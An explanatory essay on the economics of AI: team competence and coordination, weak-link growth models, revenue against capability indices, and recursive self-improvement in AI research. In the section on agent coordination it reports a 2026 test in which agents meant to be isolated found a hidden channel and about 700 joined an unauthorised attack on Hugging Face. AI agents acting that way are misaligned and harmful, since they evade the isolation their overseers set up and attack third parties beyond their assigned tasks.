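Suppose an AI scores 3 in both skills. It would beat every person in this economy on a test of individual competence. But a firm made up of its copies would still have a competence of 3, because all the copies have the same strengths and weaknesses, so the human team would outperform it. Tests that compare an AI with one person at a time can therefore exaggerate how close it is to replacing a team.

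How much the team gains depends on how uneven its members' skills are. If coders scored 7 and 3 instead of 9 and 1, each would have a competence of 4.2 alone and only 5 in a team. The example also uses a single type of AI, but firms can combine models with different strengths or train specialised versions of one model, which would give AI teams some of the same advantage.

Imas and colleagues distinguish competence from coordination, the ability to work well with others. Coordination determines how output grows as a firm adds workers. In the example, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is

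*L* · e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) · (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1),

where *L* is the firm's competence and *c* is its members' average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor is the loss from having more colleagues to coordinate with, as long as *c* is below 1. Output per worker is highest at a size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1. More competence raises output per worker by the same proportion at every size, so it doesn't change the best size. Better coordination does.

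| Coordination *c* | Best number of workers | Output per worker at that size, with competence 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (coders and writers) | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
| above 1 | no limit | grows without limit |

Each equal gain in coordination raises the best firm size by more than the last. When coordination is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, so in a large enough market a single AI firm would end up making nearly everything. Imas and colleagues describe this as a sudden shift in market structure.

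Productivity changes far less suddenly than market structure. With coordination of 1.01, a firm of a million agents would produce about 33 units per agent, only about a fifth more than a firm of 174 agents with coordination of 0.99. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is a little ad hoc and that its sharpest jumps apply to a market of unlimited size. In practice, they expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limits on capacity to prevent one firm from taking over.

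Jobs can disappear suddenly well before coordination reaches 1. In one scenario, the AI scores 4 in both skills, and a copy of it costs as much as the lowest wage people will accept. As its coordination rises from 0.80, all twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until it reaches about 0.85, when all-AI firms become cheaper than human firms and all twelve lose their jobs at once. The AI firms are less competent than the human firms, 4 against 5, but coordinate better. As with the chains, output does not jump, because the two kinds of firm are about equally productive when one replaces the other.

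In another scenario, people and AI already work in the same firm. The AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its skills improve from 3 to 3.4. The firm gradually replaces its human coders and writers, and none are left once the AI's skills reach about 3.3. Whether jobs disappear gradually or suddenly therefore depends on whether people work alongside AI or in firms that compete with it.

### How well do AI agents work together?

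Copies of one model could in principle coordinate better than people, because they can share their complete working notes and may have no rival careers to protect, but the results that Imas and colleagues cite suggest that they don't yet. Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that systems of several AI agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, because the agents misunderstood one another, lost information when handing over work or failed to check results properly. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70% on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Both studies predate the strongest models of 2026, so their results are weak evidence about current systems.

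How output grows with the number of agents is a more useful measure for this question. Imas and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Ord that output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents would raise output by only 40 to 60%. In their model, a sudden shift to giant AI firms requires a power above 1, so that doubling the agents more than doubles output. They caution that the estimate probably understates the value of AI teams because it leaves out how much sooner a team can finish.

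In a September 2026 interview, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together, and the rest to single agents working for longer. Agents trained as a group easily end up working separately instead of dividing up the job.

Another of their examples is a cybersecurity test in July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown, because the agents acted on false beliefs about how the test would be graded rather than simply doing their assigned tasks. But hundreds of agents also organised a joint attack that nobody had asked for, which takes at least some of the coordination that the 2025 studies found lacking. It is unclear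 whether 700 agents achieved more than a few dozen would have.

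## Has broader ability shown up in revenue, productivity and growth?

AI companies' revenue has grown roughly in step with the ability of their models, but the gains for their customers look much smaller so far. A possible reason comes from economic models that treat the whole economy as one job with many kinds of work, some of which AI can't yet do. In these models, AI that takes over a third of the work may add little, while AI that takes over nearly all of it adds a great deal.

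### An economy with weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe the American economy as a fixed list of tasks. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Total output is

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)),

where *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i* and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Apart from a constant, this is the generalised mean again, with *p* equal to (*σ* − 1)/*σ*. Jones and Tonetti set *σ* below 1, which makes every task a potential weak link. Even unlimited output of some tasks then leaves total output limited by the others.

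Suppose machines could suddenly do unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up a share *s* of the cost of all work today, while the rest of the economy stayed the same. Those tasks drop out of the formula, because an infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero, and output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)). The table shows output as a multiple of today's.

| Share of work automated | *σ* = 0.2 | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.7 |
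|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 2.58 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 5.04 |
| 80% | 1.50 | 1.99 | 5.00 | 43 |
| 95% | 2.11 | 3.61 | 20 | 1,086 |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by at most 2% unless *σ* is above 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put the share for all cognitive work at 33%, assuming it earns half of the two thirds of GDP that goes to labour.

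Every column shows increasing returns to breadth. With *σ* at 0.3, automating the first 1% of work adds 0.4% to output, but going from 95% to 96% adds 36% of today's output. Depth has diminishing returns, since making a machine better at a task it already does without limit adds nothing to output.

The size of the gain depends heavily on *σ*, which Jones and Tonetti lowered from 0.5 in their January 2026 draft to 0.3 in their March draft. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article that Jones published that summer, in which replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by only 19%. The formula gives that result when *σ* is 0.2. In about half a year, the predicted gain from automating half the economy fell from 100% to 35% to 19%, although expectations of what AI will do did not change.

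Jones and Tonetti also looked for weak links in American data since 1950. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine costs the same as a person, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but existing machines had kept improving, the United States would have missed at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Spreading machines to new tasks therefore seems to have mattered far more than improving them at old ones.

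That finding depends on knowing when each task became automated. No official record exists, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the dates, a measurement they call heroic. If automation was half as fast as those estimates imply, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### A slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the future adds a feedback loop in which output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output further. In their January draft, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be if growth stayed constant, and 19% higher in 2060. They warned in that draft that the numbers would change, and in the March draft the gain by 2060 is 13%.

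The loop can have increasing returns. In the January draft, a 1% increase in research spending eventually raises output by about 1.4%. Research gets a fixed share of output, so growth keeps accelerating if this elasticity is above 1. With the March draft's parameters, the elasticity is close to 1. In both drafts, growth stays modest for decades because new ideas get harder to find (3% more research eventually yields only 1% more ideas) and because people, who improve slowly, still do some of the tasks.

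Jones and Tonetti simulate three paths for automation: machines eventually do every task, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or people keep the last 3% of tasks for ever. Growth explodes in the first case and slows to about 0.5% a year in the last, yet the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. If the model is right, we can't use growth figures from the next few decades to work out which path we are on.

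The timing depends much more on the assumptions than the general pattern does. In the January draft, a single 25% rise in research productivity increases the gain by 2040 from 4% to 22%. The March draft also includes a fast case where machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, incomes become infinite before 2060, and the model presumably stops being useful at that point.

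Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this framework but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger predicts that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030. Weak links such as energy would still limit growth after that, but they would mostly not be human workers. One fair objection to Jones and Tonetti's work is that their data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly reflect the newest AI systems. The blogger's own evidence is weaker, consisting largely of METR's time horizons, which come from software and similar tasks, and the claim that the trend extends to physical work. METR itself found much shorter horizons for work that requires looking at a computer screen, and physical work such as rewiring a house is probably harder still.

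Another limitation is that the list of tasks is fixed. In Kremer's model, firms respond to better quality by making more complicated products, which makes increasing returns last longer. Jones and Tonetti treat new technology as a better way to do an old task, as a tractor is a better way to till soil. They also tried a version in which people invent new kinds of goods, and report that many of its predictions were the same.

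### Automating all work or only research

Even if breadth has increasing returns, companies might do best to automate the most valuable kind of work first. Altman and Amodei both expect much of AI's benefit to come from faster science. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that research and development (R&D) is worth less than most people think.

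American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. According to official statistics, private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this. Erdil and Barnett estimate that public R&D contributed about as much, which brings R&D's share of the growth to about a fifth. About half of the growth came from more and better equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. A 1% increase in labour of all kinds raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as Erdil and Barnett expect from a 1% increase in R&D. Even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they doubt, a 1% increase in R&D would raise output by about 0.3%, half as much as the same increase in labour.

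Erdil and Barnett also argue that research itself needs broad ability. Of the 14 tasks that an official survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone, and just one of those six was among the five most important. The tasks that need more than abstract reasoning include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI that could do the whole job could probably do many ordinary jobs too, so they expect wide automation to come before fully automated science.

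They concede that a technology used only to automate R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but claim that it would be worth more elsewhere. But the historical share of R&D is a weak guide to what would happen if researchers became thousands of times more plentiful and other workers did not. AI research might also be easier to automate than medicine, because it needs no tissue samples, faces little regulation and pays salaries high enough to justify expensive AI. Reliability also matters less in research, since a project can survive many bad ideas if it produces one very good one. Whether automating AI research could drive progress everywhere else depends on how much research needs computing power as well as ideas.

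GDP also leaves out part of the value of research. A cure for cancer might be worth far more to people than it adds to output, and Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more than AI's effect on growth. Firms capture only part of the value of their discoveries, so their revenue understates that value too.

Erdil and Barnett agree with Jones and Tonetti that widening the range of automated tasks matters most, but they disagree about the speed. Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does today.

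### When physical work is the bottleneck

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) identify physical work as the weak link. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which requires physical presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they require. AI can produce better teaching materials, for example, but a teacher still has to use them with a class of children. With physical output held fixed, each further increase in intelligence therefore adds less value. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation, which is unrelated to the saturation of benchmarks.

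The ceiling on output depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Kording and Marinescu take their elasticity from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, and Erdil and Barnett report that an earlier version of that study found 0.7. At that elasticity, if intelligence work accounts for half of all costs, the ceiling is about five times today's output. Ten times as much intelligence work would raise output to 2.4 times today's level, a hundred times as much to 3.7, and a thousand times as much to 4.5. With an elasticity of 0.2 and the same cost share, the ceiling is 1.19 times today's output. Economists who agree that the returns to intelligence saturate can therefore still disagree about whether output would first rise by 19% or by about 400%.

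The ceiling also rises if physical production grows. AI could contribute by designing better robots, or by replacing services that people now deliver in person. Kording and Marinescu model the second possibility as a higher elasticity of substitution. They find that it raises output but hurts wages, because displaced office workers would find less demand for physical work. In their baseline simulation, wages rise early in automation and then fall as people crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages keep rising throughout automation and level off sometime after it is complete.

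### Does automation spread by itself?

The models so far do little to explain why AI learns one task before another. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) attributes the order to data, which economic activity produces as a by-product. For example, each call that a call centre handles produces a recording that can be used to train AI to do the centre's work. Better data make machines more productive, which increases production and so generates more data.

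If tasks don't share data, whether machines eventually do everything depends on *σ* and on *η*, which measures how strongly extra data raise a machine's productivity. Machines eventually do everything if *σ* is at most 1/*η*. When data have diminishing returns, *η* is below 1, so this condition holds whenever tasks are complements. An economy with complementary tasks has to keep performing those for which it has little data, and so it gradually collects the data. If *σ* is above 1/*η*, the economy can concentrate on tasks where it already has plenty of data, and people may keep the others for good. Complementarity therefore limits the gains from partial automation but also helps to make automation complete.

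Data from one task can also help with another, just as learning to drive a van helps with driving a lorry. Farboodi and colleagues show that if chains of such links connect all tasks, automation eventually becomes complete, whatever the values of *σ* and *η*. This resembles Epoch AI's "deep" world, in which progress in one field carries over to others.

Complete automation could still take very long. If the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. For example, if that share fell in inverse proportion to time and reached 20% after ten years, it would reach 10% after 20 years, 5% after 40 and 1% only after 200. In a weak-link economy, most of the gain comes from automating the last few per cent of tasks, so most of the benefit would be delayed. But when Farboodi and colleagues let the economy invest in more capital, growth explodes in finite time.

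### Revenue and the capabilities index

None of these models uses a measure of AI ability, so they can't show what a gain of ten ECI points is worth. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in August 2026 that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 ECI points.

Recent figures from the two largest AI start-ups closely fit a tenfold rise in revenue for every 15 ECI points. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of about $29 billion at the end of 2025 and about $105 billion by August 2026, a 3.6-fold increase. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year implies that the best ECI score rose by almost 9 points over those months. At that rate, revenue would have grown 3.8-fold.

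| Company | End of 2025 | August 2026 | Growth | Implied growth per 15 ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $20 billion | $40 billion | 2.0x | 3x |
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $65 billion | 7.2x | 30x |
| Both | $29 billion | $105 billion | 3.6x | 9x |

The fit is close for the total, but Anthropic's revenue grew far faster than the other company's. Both sell models near the frontier, so ability at the frontier can't explain the difference. Products, customers and competition must have mattered a great deal.

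The data are also less reliable than the match suggests. OpenAI's chief financial officer gave the figure of more than $20 billion for 2025, and The Business Times reported in August 2026 that the company's revenue had passed an annual rate of $40 billion. Reuters reported Anthropic's $65 billion, for the end of July, citing one unnamed source. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources for an OpenAI figure of nearly $70 billion. If that is right, OpenAI added more annual revenue in under seven weeks than in the previous seven months, which is a reason for caution.

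The ECI is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual models typically extend about two points in each direction, so the measured rise from one model to another could easily be off by three points. If the frontier rose by 6 points, the same revenue growth implies that revenue multiplies by 25 for every 15 points. If it rose by 12, revenue multiplies by 5 for every 15 points.

Even perfect data on ability and revenue would not show that ability caused the revenue. Both grew steadily over the same period, so they would appear closely related even if neither affected the other. Revenue also depends on prices, which can change for reasons unrelated to ability, such as cheaper chips. A company that has run out of computing power can't serve more customers however good its model is, so revenue may jump when a data centre opens. Customers who signed up this year may be responding to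 last year's model. Revenue also increases ability, because it pays for the computing power behind the next model. A better test would compare what similar customers spend on models of different ability at the same time and price.

Taken at face value, the estimate supports exponential growth in value, but not the faster growth that Altman claims. It also allows a rough calculation of returns to resources. At 14 points a year, revenue grows by a factor of about 8.6 a year. Forethought cites estimates that compute grows fourfold a year and effective compute twelvefold. At those rates, revenue would rise as the 1.5 power of compute, which is an increasing return, but only as the 0.9 power of effective compute, which is a slightly diminishing one. The 1.5 power overstates the return to spending, because companies also pay for the research that improves their algorithms. Both results also measure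 revenue rather than profit.

Revenue may understate what AI is worth to customers, especially as it gets cheaper. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 talk, plots the share of American output that goes to computing. That share has stayed at a few per cent since 1985, even as computers spread everywhere, because prices fell so quickly. If AI follows the same course, its revenue could level off while people use more of it.

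### From better tools to better results

A combined $105 billion is about a third of 1% of American GDP, so even if AI were worth several times its price, it might barely show up in national statistics. Kording and Marinescu cite studies from 2025 that found only small productivity gains across the economy. Forecasts for the next decade differ widely, even when they use similar methods. Jones and Tonetti quote two of them. Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, while Aghion and Bunel, replying to him, changed some of his empirical assumptions and got 0.7. Total factor productivity in the United States normally grows about 0.8% a year, so the higher forecast would nearly double its growth, while the lower one would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

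Software is the best place to look for effects, since AI is unusually good at programming and companies adopted it early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Weak links could produce this pattern. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a program, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, testing and getting approval. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, releases rise by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56%. Further improvements in coding alone would bring sharply diminishing returns, while help with testing would become more valuable.

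Another possible explanation is that an AI writes more code than a person would for the same feature, so coding activity overstates how much work gets done. The lack of extra downloads also suggests a limit outside the software company. People have only so much time to try new programs, and some new releases may not be worth having.

Large companies show a similar gap between using AI and profiting from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not risen since the year before. Gains may still have grown, because the share doesn't measure their size. A company whose gain rose from 1% of profit to 10% would not change it. Competition may also force firms to pass savings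 on to customers, which would raise output without raising profit. And firms that have yet to reach a threshold for reorganising their work would report little benefit.

Adoption has grown more slowly than revenue. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of American firms that use AI, measured by the same Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That is about a fifth, while the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled over a similar period. Most of the new revenue therefore probably came from existing customers who spent more, though the companies also sell to consumers and to firms abroad. Heavier use by existing customers suggests that they find the better models worth paying for. AI's potential effect on national output is still limited because 78% of firms do not use it.

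Tests based on paid work help to explain why strong models have not had larger effects. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's on well-defined tasks, such as drafting a legal brief. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives AI agents entire freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video production, and measures how often the results would be acceptable to a client. When the two tests appeared in autumn 2025, the best model on GDPval matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons, but the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of projects acceptably. The tested models are now a year old, and the tests cover different occupations. But the models came from the same few months, so much of the gap probably reflects how much more a whole project requires. A freelancer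 has to work with unfamiliar file formats, keep dozens of parts consistent and notice when something looks wrong, and a client may reject the project if the freelancer fails at any one of these.

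## Can ability in AI research alone matter more than breadth?

Freelance projects and whole economies both need many abilities at once, which helps explain why AI that is strong in only some of them has changed output so little. AI research could be an exception. A system good only at improving AI could improve itself, and the improved version would be better at making the next improvement. Erdil and Barnett's finding that research adds less to growth than ordinary labour doesn't rule this out, because past growth figures are weak evidence about research that produces better researchers.

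### When does a feedback loop sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong such a loop would have to be. They start with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, *A* doubles. By one simple measure, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

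The rate of improvement depends on the number of researchers and on what they have already found. Earlier discoveries can help by providing better tools, or hinder by using up the easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues express the net effect as an elasticity: the percentage change in the rate of improvement when *A* is 1% higher and the number of researchers stays the same. Growth speeds up as *A* rises if the elasticity is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1 unless the number of researchers grows. Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors.

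AI adds a second route. Higher efficiency produces more capable models, and more capable models find improvements faster. The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the routes add up. With *Ȧ* for the rate of improvement, *C* for capability, and *ε*(*x*, *y*) for the elasticity of *x* with respect to *y*, progress accelerates by itself if

*ε*(*Ȧ*, *A*) + *ε*(*Ȧ*, *C*) · *ε*(*C*, *A*) > 1.

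Suppose the first term is 0.4. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and 1% more capability speeds up improvement by 0.5%, the second term is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The total is 0.8, and progress slows down if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. If models become more useful in research, so that the 0.5 rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and progress speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

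Because the second route is a product, one small factor can make the whole effect small. Brilliant models contribute little if researchers have no spare compute to test their ideas. Even fully automated research slows down if ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers improve. An intelligence explosion therefore isn't certain, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause one.

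### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as

(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1.

The return to research is how fast efficiency grows divided by how fast research effort grows. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets the return at 1. The last factor is about 6.5, meaning that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or about 4.5 points when it doubles. The middle factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point would have to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

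They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. In 2026, staff at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research eleven or twelve times as productive.

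The survey behind the fourfold figure is weak. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also covers only staff, who are one input to research alongside experiments and chips. Both problems suggest the true figure is below 9%.

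But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the current figure could be much higher. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent return was about 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Researchers disagree about how fast efficiency grows, and nobody outside the AI labs knows how fast research effort grows. The last row of the table below is a hypothetical case, and the other rows use published estimates of efficiency.

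| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x | 3x | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x | 3x | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3x | 5x | 0.7 | 23% |

With the highest estimate of efficiency, 9% is enough. But the last row is plausible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than it used to. The calibration is a good guide to what laboratories should measure, but we can't use it to determine which side of the threshold they are on.

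AI could more than double the pace of algorithmic progress even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. At 9% a point, each 1% improvement that people make in the algorithms eventually leads to another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. Such a loop would differ noticeably from a self-sustaining one only if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing, because progress would then slow down again.

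### Could research accelerate while the economy does not?

The loop depends only on the abilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capability, and they call the abilities that other work requires broad capability. Better algorithms may raise both, but only narrow capability helps to find the next algorithm, so broad capability doesn't appear in the condition. AI research could therefore accelerate while AI's usefulness to a hospital or a building firm grew no faster than before.

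Broad capability might not keep up with ability in AI research because it needs data that better algorithms don't supply. A computer can test in minutes whether a change to training code makes the code faster, so an AI can learn from a huge number of attempts. Judging whether a company's reorganisation was a good idea may take years, and people may never agree. Mathematics and most programming are also easy to check, so Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include them. That acceleration would affect the economy, but very unevenly.

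They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they also describe how a narrow one could become broad. An AI built to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns a new job from a few examples, which would make the shortage of data matter much less. This is more likely in Epoch AI's deep world, where research ability would bring other abilities with it, than in its contingent world.

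Breadth also matters because of revenue. Better models earn more, which pays for more chips to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model but don't estimate it. AI Futures Project estimates that revenue rises tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or about 15% a point. If compute raises capability as much as efficiency does, at 6.5 points per unit, the strength of the revenue loop is 0.15 × 6.5, or about 1. On those numbers, the loop is roughly at the threshold even without automated research.

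That result is uncertain. Revenue and ability may have risen together for other reasons, and revenue can't keep multiplying once it is a large share of the economy. Building data centres also takes longer than changing an algorithm. But customers pay for broad ability, so a laboratory whose models improved only at AI research would eventually have trouble paying for its experiments.

### A spurt that stalls

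Narrow capability may itself be too narrow. Training a model involves many algorithms, and AI will probably improve some much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that are both necessary and whose compute costs add up, so that

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

AI helps to improve only the second. Suppose each process costs 50 units of compute at the start.

| Improvement in process 2 | Cost of process 1 | Cost of process 2 | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from 1% more in process 2 |
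|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 2x | 50 | 25 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 4x | 50 | 12.5 | 1.60 | 0.20% |
| 10x | 50 | 5 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 52x | 50 | 1 | 1.96 | 0.02% |
| unlimited | 50 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

The last column is process 2's share of the total cost. As that share shrinks, the loop weakens, because further progress on process 2 hardly improves the model that would make the next improvement.

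Even a strong feedback loop can soon stop accelerating progress. Suppose the direct effect of past progress on process 2 is 0.5, and the route through AI capability has a strength of 3 times process 2's share of the cost. If that share starts at 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 3 × 0.5, or 2. Cunningham and colleagues also subtract a term for how fast the share is falling, which in this case equals process 1's share of the cost. That leaves 1.5, which is above 1, so overall progress accelerates. By the time process 2 has become two thirds more efficient, its share has fallen to 0.375 and the result is 1, so the acceleration ends with overall efficiency up by only 25%. Progress then continues but slows down unless AI starts to help with process 1.

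Anthropic reports that Claude achieved a 52-fold speed-up on one training task. But if that task were one of two processes that took equal computing time, overall efficiency would not quite double. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. For example, if low-level code already uses half of a chip's theoretical computing power, it can improve by at most a factor of two.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment that shows a spurt of this kind. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. When humans do this work, each 1% of speed-up costs about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. METR's curve for the agents comes from a single run. A stronger model might also find improvements that an earlier one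 missed, so the short spurts from a succession of models could add up to fairly steady progress.

The same arithmetic applies to people's time. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, reviewing it became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Faster agents would therefore save little time unless they also needed less supervision.

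### Has AI sped up AI research?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction in more than 90% of the work, and that it is not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. Anthropic based the figures on Slack messages and other internal records, which its own models rated.

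How much the 26% speeds up research depends on how much time it saves. If that work had taken up 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be smaller, because people still supervise this work, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

Anthropic's other figures measure activity. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports about five times as many code changes per engineer as six months earlier, and includes the company's caution that more code isn't necessarily better. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

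The best evidence on the pace of research as a whole comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its central estimate is that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

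As of September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. METR's estimate doesn't clearly contradict this. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former level. But Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". He also notes that the acceleration is clear only when one includes models Anthropic has not released.

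The size of the acceleration depends heavily on how it is measured. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this version gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's does. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations, including that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. We would expect narrow capability to produce an acceleration that shows up mainly on checkable tasks.

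Outsiders can't verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR changed its view of them several times during the assessment and lacks confidence in this conclusion.

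In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Taken literally, they imply that individuals sped up far more than the company did. If AI makes part of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes 1.7 times as fast only if that part originally took about 45% of the time. Chips, experiments and approvals could account for the other 55%. Employees may also have overestimated their gains.

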